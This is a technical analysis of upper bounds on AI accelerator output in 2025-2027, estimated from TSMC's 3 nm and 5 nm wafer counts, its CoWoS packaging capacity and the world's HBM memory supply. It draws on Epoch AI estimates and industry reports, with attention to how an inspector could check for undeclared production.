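Epoch's 3 nm wafer count is higher than SemiAnalysis's in every quarter, by 4 to 13%, and by 8% over the year. Epoch suggests its fixed wafer price may be the cause, since the real average price changes with the mix of customers and process variants. Dividing the revenue by SemiAnalysis's wafer counts gives average prices between about $20,800 and $22,700. In two of the four quarters, the average is above the top of Epoch's price range, so either 3 nm wafers cost more than Epoch thinks or SemiAnalysis's counts are a little low. The 8% difference is small compared with the uncertainty about yields.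 There is no similar cross-check for 5 nm.

The same method can be applied to 2026, although prices have become less stable. TSMC's revenue was $35.90 billion in the first quarter, and 3 nm accounted for 25% of wafer revenue. The 3 nm share rose to 30% in the second quarter, according to TSMC's next release. The Tribune's *TSMC Q3 (July- Sep) profit jumps 68.7% to USD 23.9 billion* (2026) reports a 3 nm share of 33% and total revenue of $46.72 billion for the third quarter. If wafers still account for 85% of revenue, as they did in late 2025, and a 3 nm wafer still costs $20,000, TSMC shipped roughly 380,000 3 nm wafers in the first quarter, 510,000 in the second and 650,000 in the third.

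The second-quarter figure works out at about 169,000 wafers a month. That agrees well with the monthly 3 nm capacity of 160,000 to 175,000 wafers that TechNode (2026) reports for the same quarter, citing supply-chain sources. The third-quarter figure, nearly 220,000 a month, looks too high. TechNode also reported that TSMC planned to raise 3 nm prices by up to 15% in the second half of the year. If prices rose by the full 15%, the estimate would fall to about 190,000 a month, so higher prices may explain some of the apparent increase in production.

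### Ninety million dies

TSMC's 2025 output of 2.17 million 5 nm wafers had room for about 130 million H100-size dies. At a saleable yield of 72%, about 94 million would have been usable, which is the logic bound for the year. Nvidia had shipped 6 million Blackwell dies by late October 2025. Each is about as large as an H100 die, so at 43 usable dies per wafer they would have needed only about 140,000 wafers, or 6% of TSMC's 5 nm output for the year.

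The 94 million figure uses central values, so a true upper bound would be higher. The estimate rises to about 160 million with the lowest wafer price in Epoch's range, the lowest TSMC share of world capacity (85%), 67 dies per wafer and a yield of 85%.

Better data on yields or defects would do little to fix this, because the price of a 5 nm wafer is too uncertain. Assuming $16,000 per wafer instead of $19,000 raises the revenue-based count by about 370,000 wafers, or 16 million usable dies, which is more than Nvidia's output. The count therefore couldn't refute a claim that a company had secretly made an extra 5 million dies. An outsider also can't tell from TSMC's accounts which products the wafers went into.

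Epoch AI's two estimates of the share of advanced logic wafers used for accelerators, about 10% and about 12%, both come to around 400,000 wafers. The percentages differ because Epoch AI assumes different lags between a finished wafer and a finished accelerator. For the 10% estimate, it assumes about 10 weeks and compares demand with roughly 3.8 million wafers. For the 12% estimate, it assumes 16 weeks, which moves the comparison to an earlier period with 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers.

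### Did 3 nm wafers run short in 2026?

The 2025 result depended on accelerators using a small share of the industry's output, which is no longer true at 3 nm. Chiam and colleagues noted in March 2026 that the main accelerator families (Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPU v7 and its successors, and Amazon's Trainium3) were moving to 3 nm at the same time. They projected that AI products, including the CPUs and network chips in AI servers as well as the accelerators, would take just under 60% of 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Phones and other processors would use the rest, leaving no spare capacity. TSMC couldn't quickly add more because it had run out of cleanroom space and would have to construct a new building before installing new tools.

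Later reports also describe wafers as scarce. In June, TSMC's C.C. Wei told reporters that "customer demand has outstripped what we can supply" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*), although he wasn't speaking specifically about 3 nm. Hardwareluxx reported in October that TSMC intended to convert 5 nm capacity to 3 nm. Adding the maximum capacities of the two nodes would therefore count some factory space twice.

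The supply of 3 nm wafers may not have been the only limit. Chiam and colleagues expected the shortage of CoWoS packaging to ease, but in September, Chen (2026) found in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that packaging was in short supply too. The 3 nm shortage also did not affect every accelerator, since Blackwell, which Chiam and colleagues expected to outsell Rubin in 2026, uses 5 nm wafers. Most likely, 3 nm wafers limited production of the newest accelerators in 2026 and packaging was nearly as limiting, while older accelerators had plenty of logic dies.

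During a shortage, an upper bound based on nameplate capacity, the official figure for what production lines can process, could also be too low. Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC to run its 3 nm lines above 100% of nameplate capacity in the second half of 2026, partly by moving some processing steps to other factories. Counts based on revenue avoid this problem because they start from wafers that TSMC shipped.

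Even so, a bound that uses all 3 nm wafers would be loose. Chiam and colleagues estimated that moving a quarter of the year's 437,000 smartphone wafers to accelerators would allow about 0.7 million more Rubins, or 6 per wafer. A wafer with 60 large dies and a 72% yield should be enough for 22 Rubins at two dies each. Low yields early in production could explain part of the gap, as could the CPUs and switch chips that each Rubin rack needs from the same 3 nm supply. If 6 per wafer is right, and AI gets 60% of the wafers, a bound that assumed 22 Rubins per wafer and counted all of TSMC's 3 nm output would be five or six times what the industry could make.

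## How many accelerators can TSMC's CoWoS capacity package?

The packaging bound is the number of CoWoS wafers TSMC can process, multiplied by the number of packages that fit on each wafer and the share that survive. TSMC's 2025 capacity is usually estimated at about 645,000 wafers. That would be enough for roughly 17.5 million packages the size of Nvidia's H100 but only about 9.3 million the size of its B200, so the bound depends more on the mix of products than on the uncertainty about capacity.

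### CoWoS-S, CoWoS-R and CoWoS-L

TSMC offers three versions of CoWoS, each with a different interposer. CoWoS-S, the original version, is used for the H100 and has an interposer made from a single piece of silicon. CoWoS-R uses copper wiring in layers of polymer, which costs less but can't fit as many connections into the same space. CoWoS-L uses a moulded interposer with small silicon bridges embedded in it, so the densest wiring is only where dies need it. The B200 was Nvidia's first product with such bridges, according to TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025).

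In its online guide *CoWoS*, TSMC recommends CoWoS-R or CoWoS-L for any interposer larger than 3.3 times the reticle limit, or about 2,700 mm². Silicon interposers that large are difficult to make because a lithography machine has to print them in sections and stitch the sections together. Hu and colleagues explain that using more than four sections slows production a great deal and makes the joins hard to align. One defect can also ruin the whole interposer. With CoWoS-L, TSMC can test each small silicon bridge before embedding it, so a defect wastes very little silicon. Silicon interposers are also fragile, and Patel and colleagues warn that large ones may crack during packaging.

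CoWoS-L makes large interposers practical, but they still take up more of the wafer.

### Packages per wafer

Epoch AI estimates the size of an interposer by laying out the logic dies and memory stacks, allowing 11 by 11 mm for each stack. An H100 has a logic die of roughly 26 by 31 mm, with three positions for stacks on each side. With a millimetre or two for gaps, this layout needs an interposer of about 50 by 34 mm, or 1,700 mm². Casas's *TSMC Unveils World's Largest CoWoS Interposer* describes an earlier TSMC interposer that matches this area and has room for six stacks.

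A B200 has two logic dies of about the same size and eight HBM stacks. With the dies side by side and four stacks along each side, it needs an interposer of about 53 by 55 mm, or 2,900 mm². That is 3.5 times TSMC's reticle area of 830 mm², which matches the size TSMC gives for its first CoWoS-L product in volume production.

The edge-correction formula for logic dies undercounts packages this large. On a wafer with a usable diameter of 294 mm, it gives 24 H100 packages and 11 B200 packages, but 28 and 16 fit when the rectangles are laid out in a regular grid. Using the formula would set the B200 bound almost a third too low.

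| | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Interposer size | 50 × 34 mm | 53 × 55 mm |
| Packages per wafer, by formula | 24 | 11 |
| Packages per wafer, by grid | 28 | 16 |
| Packaging yield | 97% | 90% |
| Finished packages per 1,000 wafers | 27,160 | 14,400 |

The 97% yield is the middle of Epoch AI's 95 to 99% range for CoWoS-S. Epoch AI assumes a lower yield for CoWoS-L, and the 90% used here is only an illustration. With these figures, the same packaging capacity produces 47% fewer B200s than H100s. The drop would still be 43% if the yields were equal, so most of it comes from geometry.

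The 14,400 B200s provide more computing power than the larger number of H100s from the same number of wafers. At about 2.5 H100-equivalents (H100e) each, the B200s provide about 36,000 H100e, a third more than the H100s.

Interposers are still getting larger. In April 2026, TSMC said it was mass-producing 5.5-reticle packages with yields above 98%, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap*. A wafer would hold nine square interposers of that size. TSMC plans a 14-reticle version for 2028, and a wafer would hold only two or three of those.

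### Blackwell's packaging problem in 2024

A new product can also have a much lower packaging yield than a mature one. In August 2024, CRN's *Nvidia Delays Next-Gen Blackwell GPUs Due To Design Issues* cited reports that Blackwell would be delayed by three months or more. In *Nvidia's Blackwell Reworked*, Patel, Chu and Nishball (2024) wrote that Nvidia was having major problems reaching high-volume production and would ship more Hoppers to make up part of the shortfall.

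SemiAnalysis thought the cause might be heat expanding the logic dies, bridges, interposer and substrate by different amounts, which would warp the package until it failed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia partners indirectly confirm Blackwell B200 GPU delay*. Nobody had officially confirmed this. Nvidia also reportedly had to redesign the top metal layers of the logic die. According to Culpium's *Nvidia's Blackwell Back on Track. Servers Ship in December*, Nvidia's partners had planned to ship NVL72 servers in early November, postponed them to January, and then brought them forward to December.

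Epoch AI attributes the recovery to a mask change, which resolved the yield problem by late 2024. A mask is the template that a lithography machine uses to print one layer of a circuit. New masks can't repair wafers that have already passed that step, so good and bad batches may be in production at the same time.

This makes it hard to convert wafers into accelerators. If 60% of B200 packages worked before the change and 90% afterwards, a thousand packaging wafers would give 9,600 accelerators before and 14,400 after, with no change in TSMC's capacity. Using the later yield for the earlier period would overstate output by half but still give a valid upper bound. Using the earlier yield after the problem was fixed would be worse, because the supposed maximum would be a third too low.

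### Where the capacity figures come from

Without official figures, Epoch AI uses these estimates from industry sources:

| End of year | Wafers per month |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 90,000–110,000 |

Epoch AI's main source for the series is SemiWiki, a semiconductor website. *CoWoS Capacity Set to Skyrocket by 2026*, which Nenni posted on its forum around the end of 2024, gives all four ranges in an article from the newsletter SEMI Vision. The 2025 range was therefore a forecast. For that year, Epoch AI also cites the research firm TrendForce, whose *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024) gives 70,000 for the end of 2025 and 90,000 for the end of 2026. TrendForce took these figures from a Taiwanese newspaper, which cited institutional investors. The two articles probably draw on the same material,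 because both estimate that a new plant in Tainan has floor space for 40,000 to 50,000 wafers a month and add that TSMC is unlikely to use all of it for CoWoS.

Much of the evidence on capacity comes from companies that sell equipment to TSMC. In March 2024, TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Sensing Increased Orders Again, CoWoS Production Capacity Surges* (2024) reported new orders for tools due in the fourth quarter. On that basis, it suggested that capacity might exceed 40,000 wafers a month by the end of the year, instead of the expected 35,000. DIGITIMES's *傳2027年CoWoS月產能至少20萬片 設備廠苦等台積訂單分配完畢* (2026) cited the size of TSMC's new buildings, their construction progress and the equipment needs that TSMC had given suppliers for 2027. This is good evidence of what TSMC plans to install, but weaker evidence of what its lines can process on a given date.

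According to AnandTech, TSMC planned in 2024 to expand CoWoS capacity by more than 60% a year until at least 2026. Growth of exactly 60% a year from the middle of the 2023 range would give about 59,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026. That is a minimum, and recent press estimates are around twice as high.

Earlier forecasts were also too low. Tom's Hardware's *AMD and Nvidia GPUs Consume Lion's Share of TSMC's CoWoS Capacity* reported DigiTimes's mid-2023 forecast of 11,000 wafers a month by the end of that year and about 20,000 by the end of 2024. The later estimate for the end of 2024 is almost double DigiTimes's figure. An inspector who treated the forecast as an upper limit would have concluded that much of TSMC's real output was impossible.

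To get from year-end rates to a year's supply, Epoch AI assumes that capacity rises in a straight line. For 2025, the middle of the ranges rises from 37,500 to 70,000 wafers a month, an average of 53,750, or 645,000 over the year. The low ends of the ranges give 600,000 and the high ends 690,000. A strict upper bound should use 690,000 and a yield of 99%, which allows 10.9 million B200-size packages or 19.1 million H100-size ones. (In a separate calculation, Epoch AI puts the supply for accelerators shipped in 2025 at only 580,000 to 625,000 wafers, because TSMC packages them about eight weeks before they ship.)

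### The spread in figures for 2026 and 2027

Forecasts of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in 2026 have varied by about a factor of two. In August 2024, Chen and Shen forecast 70,000 to 80,000 wafers a month in *TSMC to see CoWoS production capacity reach 60,000 wafers in 2025*. Later that year, Wccftech reported a plan for 130,000 a month, and TechSpot reported that capacity could reach 140,000 to 150,000.

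Published figures for CoWoS capacity still differed in the autumn of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* cites over 106,000 wafers a month in 2026 and a target of 227,000 in 2027. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs?* gives over 130,000 and 200,000 for the same years. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, attributes a similar figure for 2027 to "market chatter".

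Some of these numbers may be annual averages and others year-end rates. TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* gives 130,000 as the rate at the end of 2026. If capacity rose steadily to that level from 70,000 a year earlier, it averaged 100,000 over the year, so the 106,000 could be an annual average. Similarly, steady growth from 130,000 to 227,000 in 2027 would average about 179,000, close to the average of 180,000 that DIGITIMES expects TSMC's customers to need, as reported in UDN's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*. This reading fits the numbers well, but most of the reports don't specify which type of figure they give.

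The DIGITIMES figure of 2.165 million wafers for the year is also an estimate of demand, which TSMC may not be able to meet. It covers only TSMC. Adding DIGITIMES's estimate of 466,000 wafers for similar packaging at ASE and Amkor would raise the monthly average to about 219,000, so a monthly figure above 200,000 could also come from counting companies other than TSMC.

Installed capacity may not all be usable, either. Tom's Hardware reports that a Blackwell takes three to four times as long to test as a Hopper, and that a Rubin could take up to seven times as long. If TSMC or its partners have too few testers, packages will wait to be tested even when the packaging line could produce more. New tools can now take eight months to arrive, so a planned expansion can easily slip into the next year.

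An average of 100,000 wafers a month in 2026, or 1.2 million over the year, would be enough for 19 million B200-size packages before losses, or 11 million at nine per wafer. DIGITIMES's figures for 2027 suggest a number per wafer near the lower end of this range. It expects 26 million high-end accelerators, with TSMC packaging 85.8% of them, or about 22 million. Dividing by 2.165 million wafers gives about 10 accelerators per wafer. The true number per wafer should be somewhat higher, because server CPUs will use some of those wafers.

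### When was the packaging bound tight?

Epoch AI compares its capacity series with the wafers that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon must have needed for their accelerators:

| Quarter | Share of CoWoS capacity used by the four designers |
|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 98% |
| Q1 2025 | 99% |
| Q2 2025 | 83% |
| Q3 2025 | 86% |
| Q4 2025 | 84% |

If these figures are right, the packaging bound was only 1 to 2% above the four designers' output in the winter of 2024–25, and 16 to 20% above it from the second quarter of 2025. Other designers probably used some of the difference, and some may have been idle capacity or an error in the estimates.

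The two highest percentages look more precise than they are. Capacity at the end of 2024 is uncertain by about 7% in either direction, so the 98% could be anywhere from 92% to 105%. Timing adds further error, because Epoch AI assigns the packaging of the 600,000 to 700,000 unsold H20s mostly to these two quarters. At H100 size, they would have needed about 24,000 wafers, nearly a fifth of the capacity available in the first quarter of 2025. Epoch AI calls its estimate for that quarter fragile, because in many runs of its model the designers use more capacity than existed. It is much more confident about 2025 as a whole, for which the chance of this was close to zero.

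Packaging seems to have been very scarce that winter and less so later in 2025, but the totals combine different kinds of packaging. Epoch AI mentions industry reports that stocks of CoWoS-S built up in mid-2025 while CoWoS-L remained scarce. Blackwell production could therefore have been at its limit even with 14 to 17% of all CoWoS capacity left over. A bound for Blackwell should count only the lines that can do CoWoS-L, but the public capacity series doesn't list those separately.

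The shortage was evident again in 2026. In July, TSMC's C.C. Wei called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). In September, Chen reported that TSMC was adjusting how it divided advanced capacity among customers. Neither report gives a utilisation rate, so it is unclear whether packaging was as scarce as in early 2025.

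### Dividing the wafers among customers

To bound one company's accelerator production, an analyst needs to know how many of TSMC's packaging wafers the company received. Some estimates come from supply-chain sources who know about orders. In 2023, DigiTimes's sources said that Nvidia and AMD together used 70 to 80% of capacity and Broadcom about 10%. For 2025, SEMI Vision forecast shares of 63% for Nvidia, 13% for Broadcom, and 8% each for AMD and Marvell.

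Epoch AI works backwards from its estimates of each designer's accelerators to the number of wafers needed to package them. For 2025 it gets 377,000 wafers for Nvidia, 81,000 for Google and 55,000 for AMD, broadly in line with outside estimates such as JP Morgan's. But Epoch AI's wafer figures aren't an independent check on the number of accelerators, because converting them back into packages would return the accelerator estimates it started with.

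Supply-chain estimates avoid this circularity, but they often list the company that ordered the packaging rather than the one that designed the accelerator. Broadcom orders packaging for Google's TPUs and may also order it for chips designed by Meta. Counting Broadcom's whole share as Google's would overstate the TPU bound.

Even a correct allocation gives the wrong number of accelerators if the customer changes products. In 2024, Nvidia was reportedly planning the B200A, a cheaper Blackwell with one logic die and four memory stacks. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shifts to CoWoS-L packaging for Blackwell GPU production ramp-up* describes it as a CoWoS-S product, and judging by its layout, at least as many B200As as H100s would fit on a wafer. TechPowerUp later cited the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo as saying that Nvidia had dropped the B200A and would cut Hopper production from early 2025 in favour of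 Blackwells with two dies. An analyst who still expected the B200A would have assumed about 28 packages per wafer, when only 16 of the two-die packages fit.

Suppose Nvidia receives 10,000 packaging wafers in a month. At the yields in the first table, those wafers would be enough for 272,000 H100s, 144,000 B200s, or 208,000 accelerators if Nvidia split the wafers equally between the two. An inspector who knows the allocation but not the split has to use 272,000 as the upper limit. If Nvidia made only B200s, that limit would be almost twice its actual output.

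## How many accelerators can the supply of high-bandwidth memory equip?

A B200 and a B300 take up the same space on a packaging wafer, but a B300 has 50% more memory, 288 GB instead of 192 GB. The same packaging capacity can therefore produce as many B300s as B200s, but the same supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) can equip only two-thirds as many. The world's 2025 supply of HBM, worth about $35 billion, was enough for roughly 8 million B300s or 12 million B200s, assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte. That price is inferred and is the weakest part of the calculation.

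### How a stack is made

HBM is built from DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. The maker fabricates memory dies on a 300 mm wafer and gives them copper-filled vertical holes like those in an interposer. To make such holes in an interposer, according to Patel and colleagues, a machine etches narrow pits into the silicon, lines them with insulation and fills them with copper. After filling the holes, the HBM maker grinds the wafer to expose the copper, bonds the thinned dies in a stack on a base die and tests the stack.

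One bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If each layer has a probability $s$ of being good and bonding correctly, and failures are independent, a stack of $n$ layers works with probability $s^n$:

| Success per layer | 8 layers | 12 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 89% | 85% |
| 98% | 85% | 78% | 72% |
| 95% | 66% | 54% | 44% |

These success rates are illustrative, because memory makers don't publish theirs. *HBM4 Prices Set to Double for AI Chip Makers by 2027* (Hart, 2026) reports SK hynix's claim that yields for HBM4, the newest generation, are approaching those of its predecessor, HBM3E, but gives no percentage for either. Stack yield matters only when an estimate starts from memory wafers. Estimates that start from stacks sold or from revenue already count only good stacks, so subtracting yield losses would count them twice.

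### Wafers, gigabits, stacks and dollars

Reports on HBM supply use four different units. Factories plan in wafers per month, memory makers measure output in gigabits, accelerator designers need whole stacks, and investors want figures in dollars.

To convert between them, suppose a maker processes 1,000 wafers. At 11 by 11 mm each, about 500 dies fit on a wafer. If 80% of the dies work, and each of 12 layers succeeds 99% of the time, the wafers yield:

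| Unit | Output of 1,000 wafers |
|---|---|
| Working memory dies | 400,000 |
| Finished 12-layer stacks | 29,500 |
| Gigabytes, at 36 GB per stack | 1.06 million |
| Gigabits | 8.5 million |
| Revenue, at $15 per GB | $16 million |
| B300s, before packaging losses | 3,700 |

Wafer figures are the hardest to use, partly because the same lines can make ordinary DRAM. Hart reports that Samsung is raising capacity on its newest DRAM process to 200,000 wafers a month. If all of those wafers were used for HBM, they would yield about 2.5 billion GB a year at the rate in the table. That is more than twice the amount implied by Samsung's third of the 2026 market at Hart's prices, so most of the wafers presumably have another use.

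A count of stacks is better, but the analyst also has to know how many layers each stack has. In its *Fiscal Q3 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025), from June 2025, Micron forecast that shipments of its 12-layer HBM3E would overtake those of the 8-layer version the following quarter. A million stacks hold 24 million GB if they have 8 layers and 36 million GB if they have 12.

A B300 has 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, which takes eight 36 GB stacks. There are eight gigabits in a gigabyte, so each stack holds 288 gigabits, and someone who confuses the two units will conclude that one stack equips a whole accelerator.

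Advertised capacity can also be lower than the capacity in the package. An H200 has six 24 GB stacks, or 144 GB in total, but Nvidia advertises 141 GB. Hart gives 180 GB for the B200, although its eight stacks hold 192 GB. Using 180 GB instead of 192 GB would raise the B200 bound by almost 7%.

### A supply series built from revenue

Epoch AI measures HBM supply in dollars because the best-known public totals are in dollars. It anchors its series to Micron's estimates of the world market, about $18 billion for 2024 and $35 billion for 2025. Goldman Sachs's figure for 2025 is $36 billion.

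Dividing each total by four would miss the uneven growth within each year, so Epoch AI estimates the quarters separately:

$$\text{world HBM market} = \frac{\text{one supplier's HBM revenue}}{\text{that supplier's share of the market}}$$

The market shares come from the research firm Counterpoint. Epoch AI takes revenue from Micron's disclosures where it can. Micron's *Fiscal Q4 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) put HBM revenue at nearly $2 billion for the quarter that ended in August 2025. If Micron's share was 21%, the world market was about $9.5 billion. A 20% share would imply $10 billion, and a 22% share would imply $9.1 billion.

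SK hynix's larger share makes the division less sensitive to a one-point error, but its HBM revenue is an estimate. The company said HBM was about 30% of its DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2024 and 40% in the fourth, and Epoch AI estimates HBM revenue by multiplying such percentages by total DRAM revenue.

| Estimated HBM market | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $2.5bn | $3.5bn | $4.9bn | $7.5bn | $18.4bn |
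| 2025 | $6.5bn | $7.9bn | $9.5bn | $11.2bn | $35.1bn |

The annual totals match the anchors because Epoch AI checks the quarters against them, so the match isn't independent confirmation. Counterpoint needs its own estimate of the whole market to calculate a market share, so dividing by that share mostly recovers the estimate rather than independently measuring the market. Micron's quarters also end about a month before calendar quarters, which adds a small timing error of about 6% in a market growing 20% a quarter.

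### How many B300s could $35 billion of memory equip?

If $R$ is the year's HBM revenue, $c$ the price per gigabyte, $m$ the memory in one accelerator and $q$ again the share of packages that survive, the memory bound becomes

$$M = \frac{R\,q}{c\,m}$$

The value of $c$ is hard to determine because contract prices are private, but we can infer one from Epoch AI's cost estimate for the H200, which uses HBM3E. The estimate for all the components is $3,480. At Epoch AI's prices for wafers and packaging, and the yields used earlier for the H100, the logic die costs roughly $410 and the packaging $440. Subtracting these and $250 to $800 for other parts (Epoch AI's range across all accelerators) leaves $1,830 to $2,380 for 141 GB of memory, or about $13 to $17 per gigabyte.

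At $15 per GB, $35 billion buys 2.33 billion GB of high-bandwidth memory. Each B300 uses 288 GB, so that is enough for 8.1 million B300s before packaging losses, or 7.3 million if 90% of packages survive. The table shows how the number of accelerators changes with price and product, before packaging losses.

| If all HBM went into | $13 per GB | $15 per GB | $17 per GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 (288 GB) | 9.3 million | 8.1 million | 7.1 million |
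| B200 (192 GB) | 14.0 million | 12.2 million | 10.7 million |
| H200 (144 GB) | 18.7 million | 16.2 million | 14.3 million |

A strict upper bound has to use the lowest plausible memory price, because at a lower price the same revenue corresponds to more memory. If the product mix is unknown, the bound must also assume that every accelerator is the one with the least memory. Together, these two assumptions raise the limit from 8.1 million to 18.7 million accelerators when only these three products are considered. Including accelerators with less memory than an H200 would raise it further.

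The mix also determines which input runs out first. TSMC's estimated 645,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025 had room for 10.3 million packages of the B200's or B300's size. At every price in the table, memory would have run out before packaging if only B300s had been made, and packaging would have run out first if only B200s had been. At $15, memory becomes the limit when the average package holds more than 226 GB. Nvidia's move from the B200 to the B300 during 2025 therefore made memory more likely to be the limit.

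### How much of the supply did the four designers use?

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used 64 to 68% of the world's HBM by value throughout 2024, so a bound based on the whole supply would have been around 50% above their output. Their share rose to about 85% in the first quarter of 2025, 92% in the third and 97% in the fourth, when the bound would have been only about 3% above their output.

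The last figure is uncertain because Epoch AI assigns much of the HBM in Nvidia's year-end inventory to the fourth quarter, although Nvidia's financial year ends almost four weeks after the calendar year. The figure also depends on the assumed price of HBM. Epoch AI calculates how many gigabytes of memory the designers needed, multiplies by that price, and divides by a market total based on suppliers' revenue. If the assumed price were 10% too high, the true figure would be 88%, and if it were 5% too low, the four designers would have used more HBM than existed.

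Annual figures are steadier, and Epoch AI puts the chance that estimated demand exceeded supply over the whole of 2025 at about 5%. TrendForce's shares for the year are close to Epoch AI's for each company, at 68% for Nvidia, 10% for AMD, 9% for Google and 8% for Amazon, but they add up to 95%, compared with Epoch AI's 90%. An inspector looking for undeclared accelerators would care mainly about the memory left over for everyone else, which is $3.5 billion on Epoch AI's figures and half that on TrendForce's.

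Nvidia accounts for most of the change. Epoch AI estimates that its share of the market rose from 46% in 2024 to 69% in 2025, as its HBM spending went from about $8.4 billion to $24.3 billion. Epoch AI attributes this to Blackwell accelerators, which have far more memory than their predecessors, and to US export restrictions that took effect in December 2024, which cut China's purchases and left more HBM for American designers.

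For the first cause, Epoch AI compares the B300's 288 GB with the H100's 80 GB. This somewhat overstates the increase, because by late 2024 most accelerators Nvidia sold were H200s, which have 141 GB. Even so, memory purchases grew much faster than accelerator output. If Nvidia had switched entirely from H200s to B300s at a constant price per gigabyte, spending 2.9 times as much on HBM would have equipped only about 1.4 times as many accelerators.

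### Memory that can't become accelerators

The supply of HBM can exceed what accelerator makers use for several reasons, most obviously stockpiling. Some of the stacks sold in 2024 went into Chinese stockpiles ahead of the export restrictions, which probably explains part of the low utilisation that year. The bound is looser in a year when buyers add to their stockpiles. When they draw them down, a bound based only on that year's sales can be too low, so an analyst needs to add the opening stock.

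A less visible limit is qualification, the testing an accelerator designer does before buying a supplier's stacks in volume, to check that they meet its requirements for speed, heat and reliability. Stacks that fail at one customer may still be good enough for another. If a supplier with a third of world output fails to qualify at Nvidia, Nvidia's own memory bound falls by a third, but the world bound stays the same as long as other customers want the stacks. Epoch AI names shifting qualification dates for HBM3E as one reason the market grew unevenly.

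Dollar and gigabyte totals also mix memory generations that aren't interchangeable. A 16 GB stack of HBM2e, an older type used in Huawei's Ascend 910B, adds to the world total but can't replace a stack in a B300. A bound for one product should count only the generation that product uses.

Hart reports that some designers are considering less memory per accelerator, including a move from 12-layer to 8-layer stacks, because supply is short. If the maker had enough base dies and bonding machines, the same memory dies would make 50% more stacks, which could equip 50% more accelerators with eight stacks each. The cost per gigabit would be higher, since each base die would serve fewer memory dies. An analyst who kept using the old memory capacity per accelerator would set the bound a third too low.

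### HBM4 and the memory shortage of 2026

The newest accelerators, including Nvidia's Rubin, use HBM4, which doubles the width of each stack's data connection to 2,048 bits. A Rubin with eight 36 GB stacks has 288 GB, the same as a B300, so the move to HBM4 doesn't by itself change the number of gigabytes per accelerator. CNews' *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет* (2026) quotes the Samsung executive Jaejoong Kim as saying that the next generations, HBM4E and HBM5, will have larger dies and more metal layers. Fewer dies will then fit on each wafer, so estimates based on wafer counts will need a new figure for gigabytes per wafer.

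The memory and logic bounds are also less separate for HBM4E. Micron makes its own HBM4 base dies but plans to buy its HBM4E base dies from TSMC, so a shortage of foundry wafers could limit the supply of memory as well as logic dies.

All three suppliers describe a severe shortage. Samsung said in October 2026 that it had allocated all its HBM4 output for 2027. According to The Business Times' *Micron’s AI-fueled revenue forecast blows past estimates, backlog swells*, Micron has agreements for most of its 2027 HBM, and its chief operating officer, Manish Bhatia, called memory "the chief constraint in AI". HK01's *記憶體短缺至2030年* (2026) reports that 14 technology companies have booked all of SK hynix's DRAM and HBM capacity until 2029. Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix* makes a weaker claim, that long-term agreements cover over half of planned capacity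 for 2027 and 2028.

Sellers have an interest in talking about scarcity, and TSMC described its packaging as extremely tight in the same year. These statements are good evidence that little HBM sat unused in 2026, but they don't show whether memory, packaging or 3 nm wafers ran out first. A CNews report that HBM demand is about twice the supply doesn't show this either, because unmet orders don't affect how many accelerators the existing stacks can equip.

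Memory makers can raise HBM output without building a new factory by converting lines that make ordinary DRAM. Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* cites a Samsung executive's estimate that HBM could be nearly 30% of DRAM production in 2027, up from 20% in 2026. A bound for 2027 based on the HBM lines of 2026 could therefore be well below actual output. Conversion uses a lot of wafers, because HBM takes more than three times as much wafer area as the same amount of ordinary memory, according to HK01. Micron expects the first wafers from its new factories in mid-2027 but says they will take a few more quarters to make much difference, and HK01 expects volume production at SK hynix's new factories in 2028 at the earliest.

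### When prices rise faster than output

When shortages raise prices, memory supply measured in dollars grows even if nobody makes more memory. Hart cites a Korea Economic Daily report that a 36 GB stack of HBM4 cost about $600 in 2026 and could cost $1,300 in 2027. *HBM prices set to double in 2027* (Han, 2026) also reports that prices could more than double, citing memory industry sources.

Hart estimates the 2026 HBM market at $54.6 billion. If all of it had been HBM4 at the 2026 price of $600 a stack, it would have paid for 91 million stacks, enough for 11.4 million accelerators with eight stacks each. At the 2027 price of $1,300, the same 91 million stacks would bring in $118 billion. Dividing that revenue by the 2026 price would give enough memory for 24.6 million accelerators, more than double the true number. The opposite mistake, dividing 2026 revenue by the 2027 price, is worse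 for an upper bound because it gives only 5.3 million accelerators, less than half of what the supply allowed.

HBM customers often agree prices long in advance, so current price reports don't solve this problem. By December 2025, Micron had settled price and volume for its entire 2026 HBM supply. The right price to use for its 2026 revenue is therefore the contract price, even if market prices changed later.

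Rising prices for ordinary DRAM can also make estimates of HBM revenue too high, because they reduce HBM's share of a supplier's memory revenue. Asianet Newsable's *MU Stock Drops After Hours* reports that Micron's quarterly revenue rose 379% in a year, with a gross margin of 87%, mostly because of higher prices. Suppose a supplier earns $4 billion from HBM and $6 billion from ordinary DRAM, so HBM is 40% of the total. If ordinary DRAM quadruples in price and nothing else changes, HBM falls to 14% of revenue. An analyst who still used 40% would estimate $11.2 billion of HBM revenue instead of $4 billion. Epoch AI's method for SK hynix would be exposed to this error in 2026 unless SK hynix kept disclosing up-to-date percentages.

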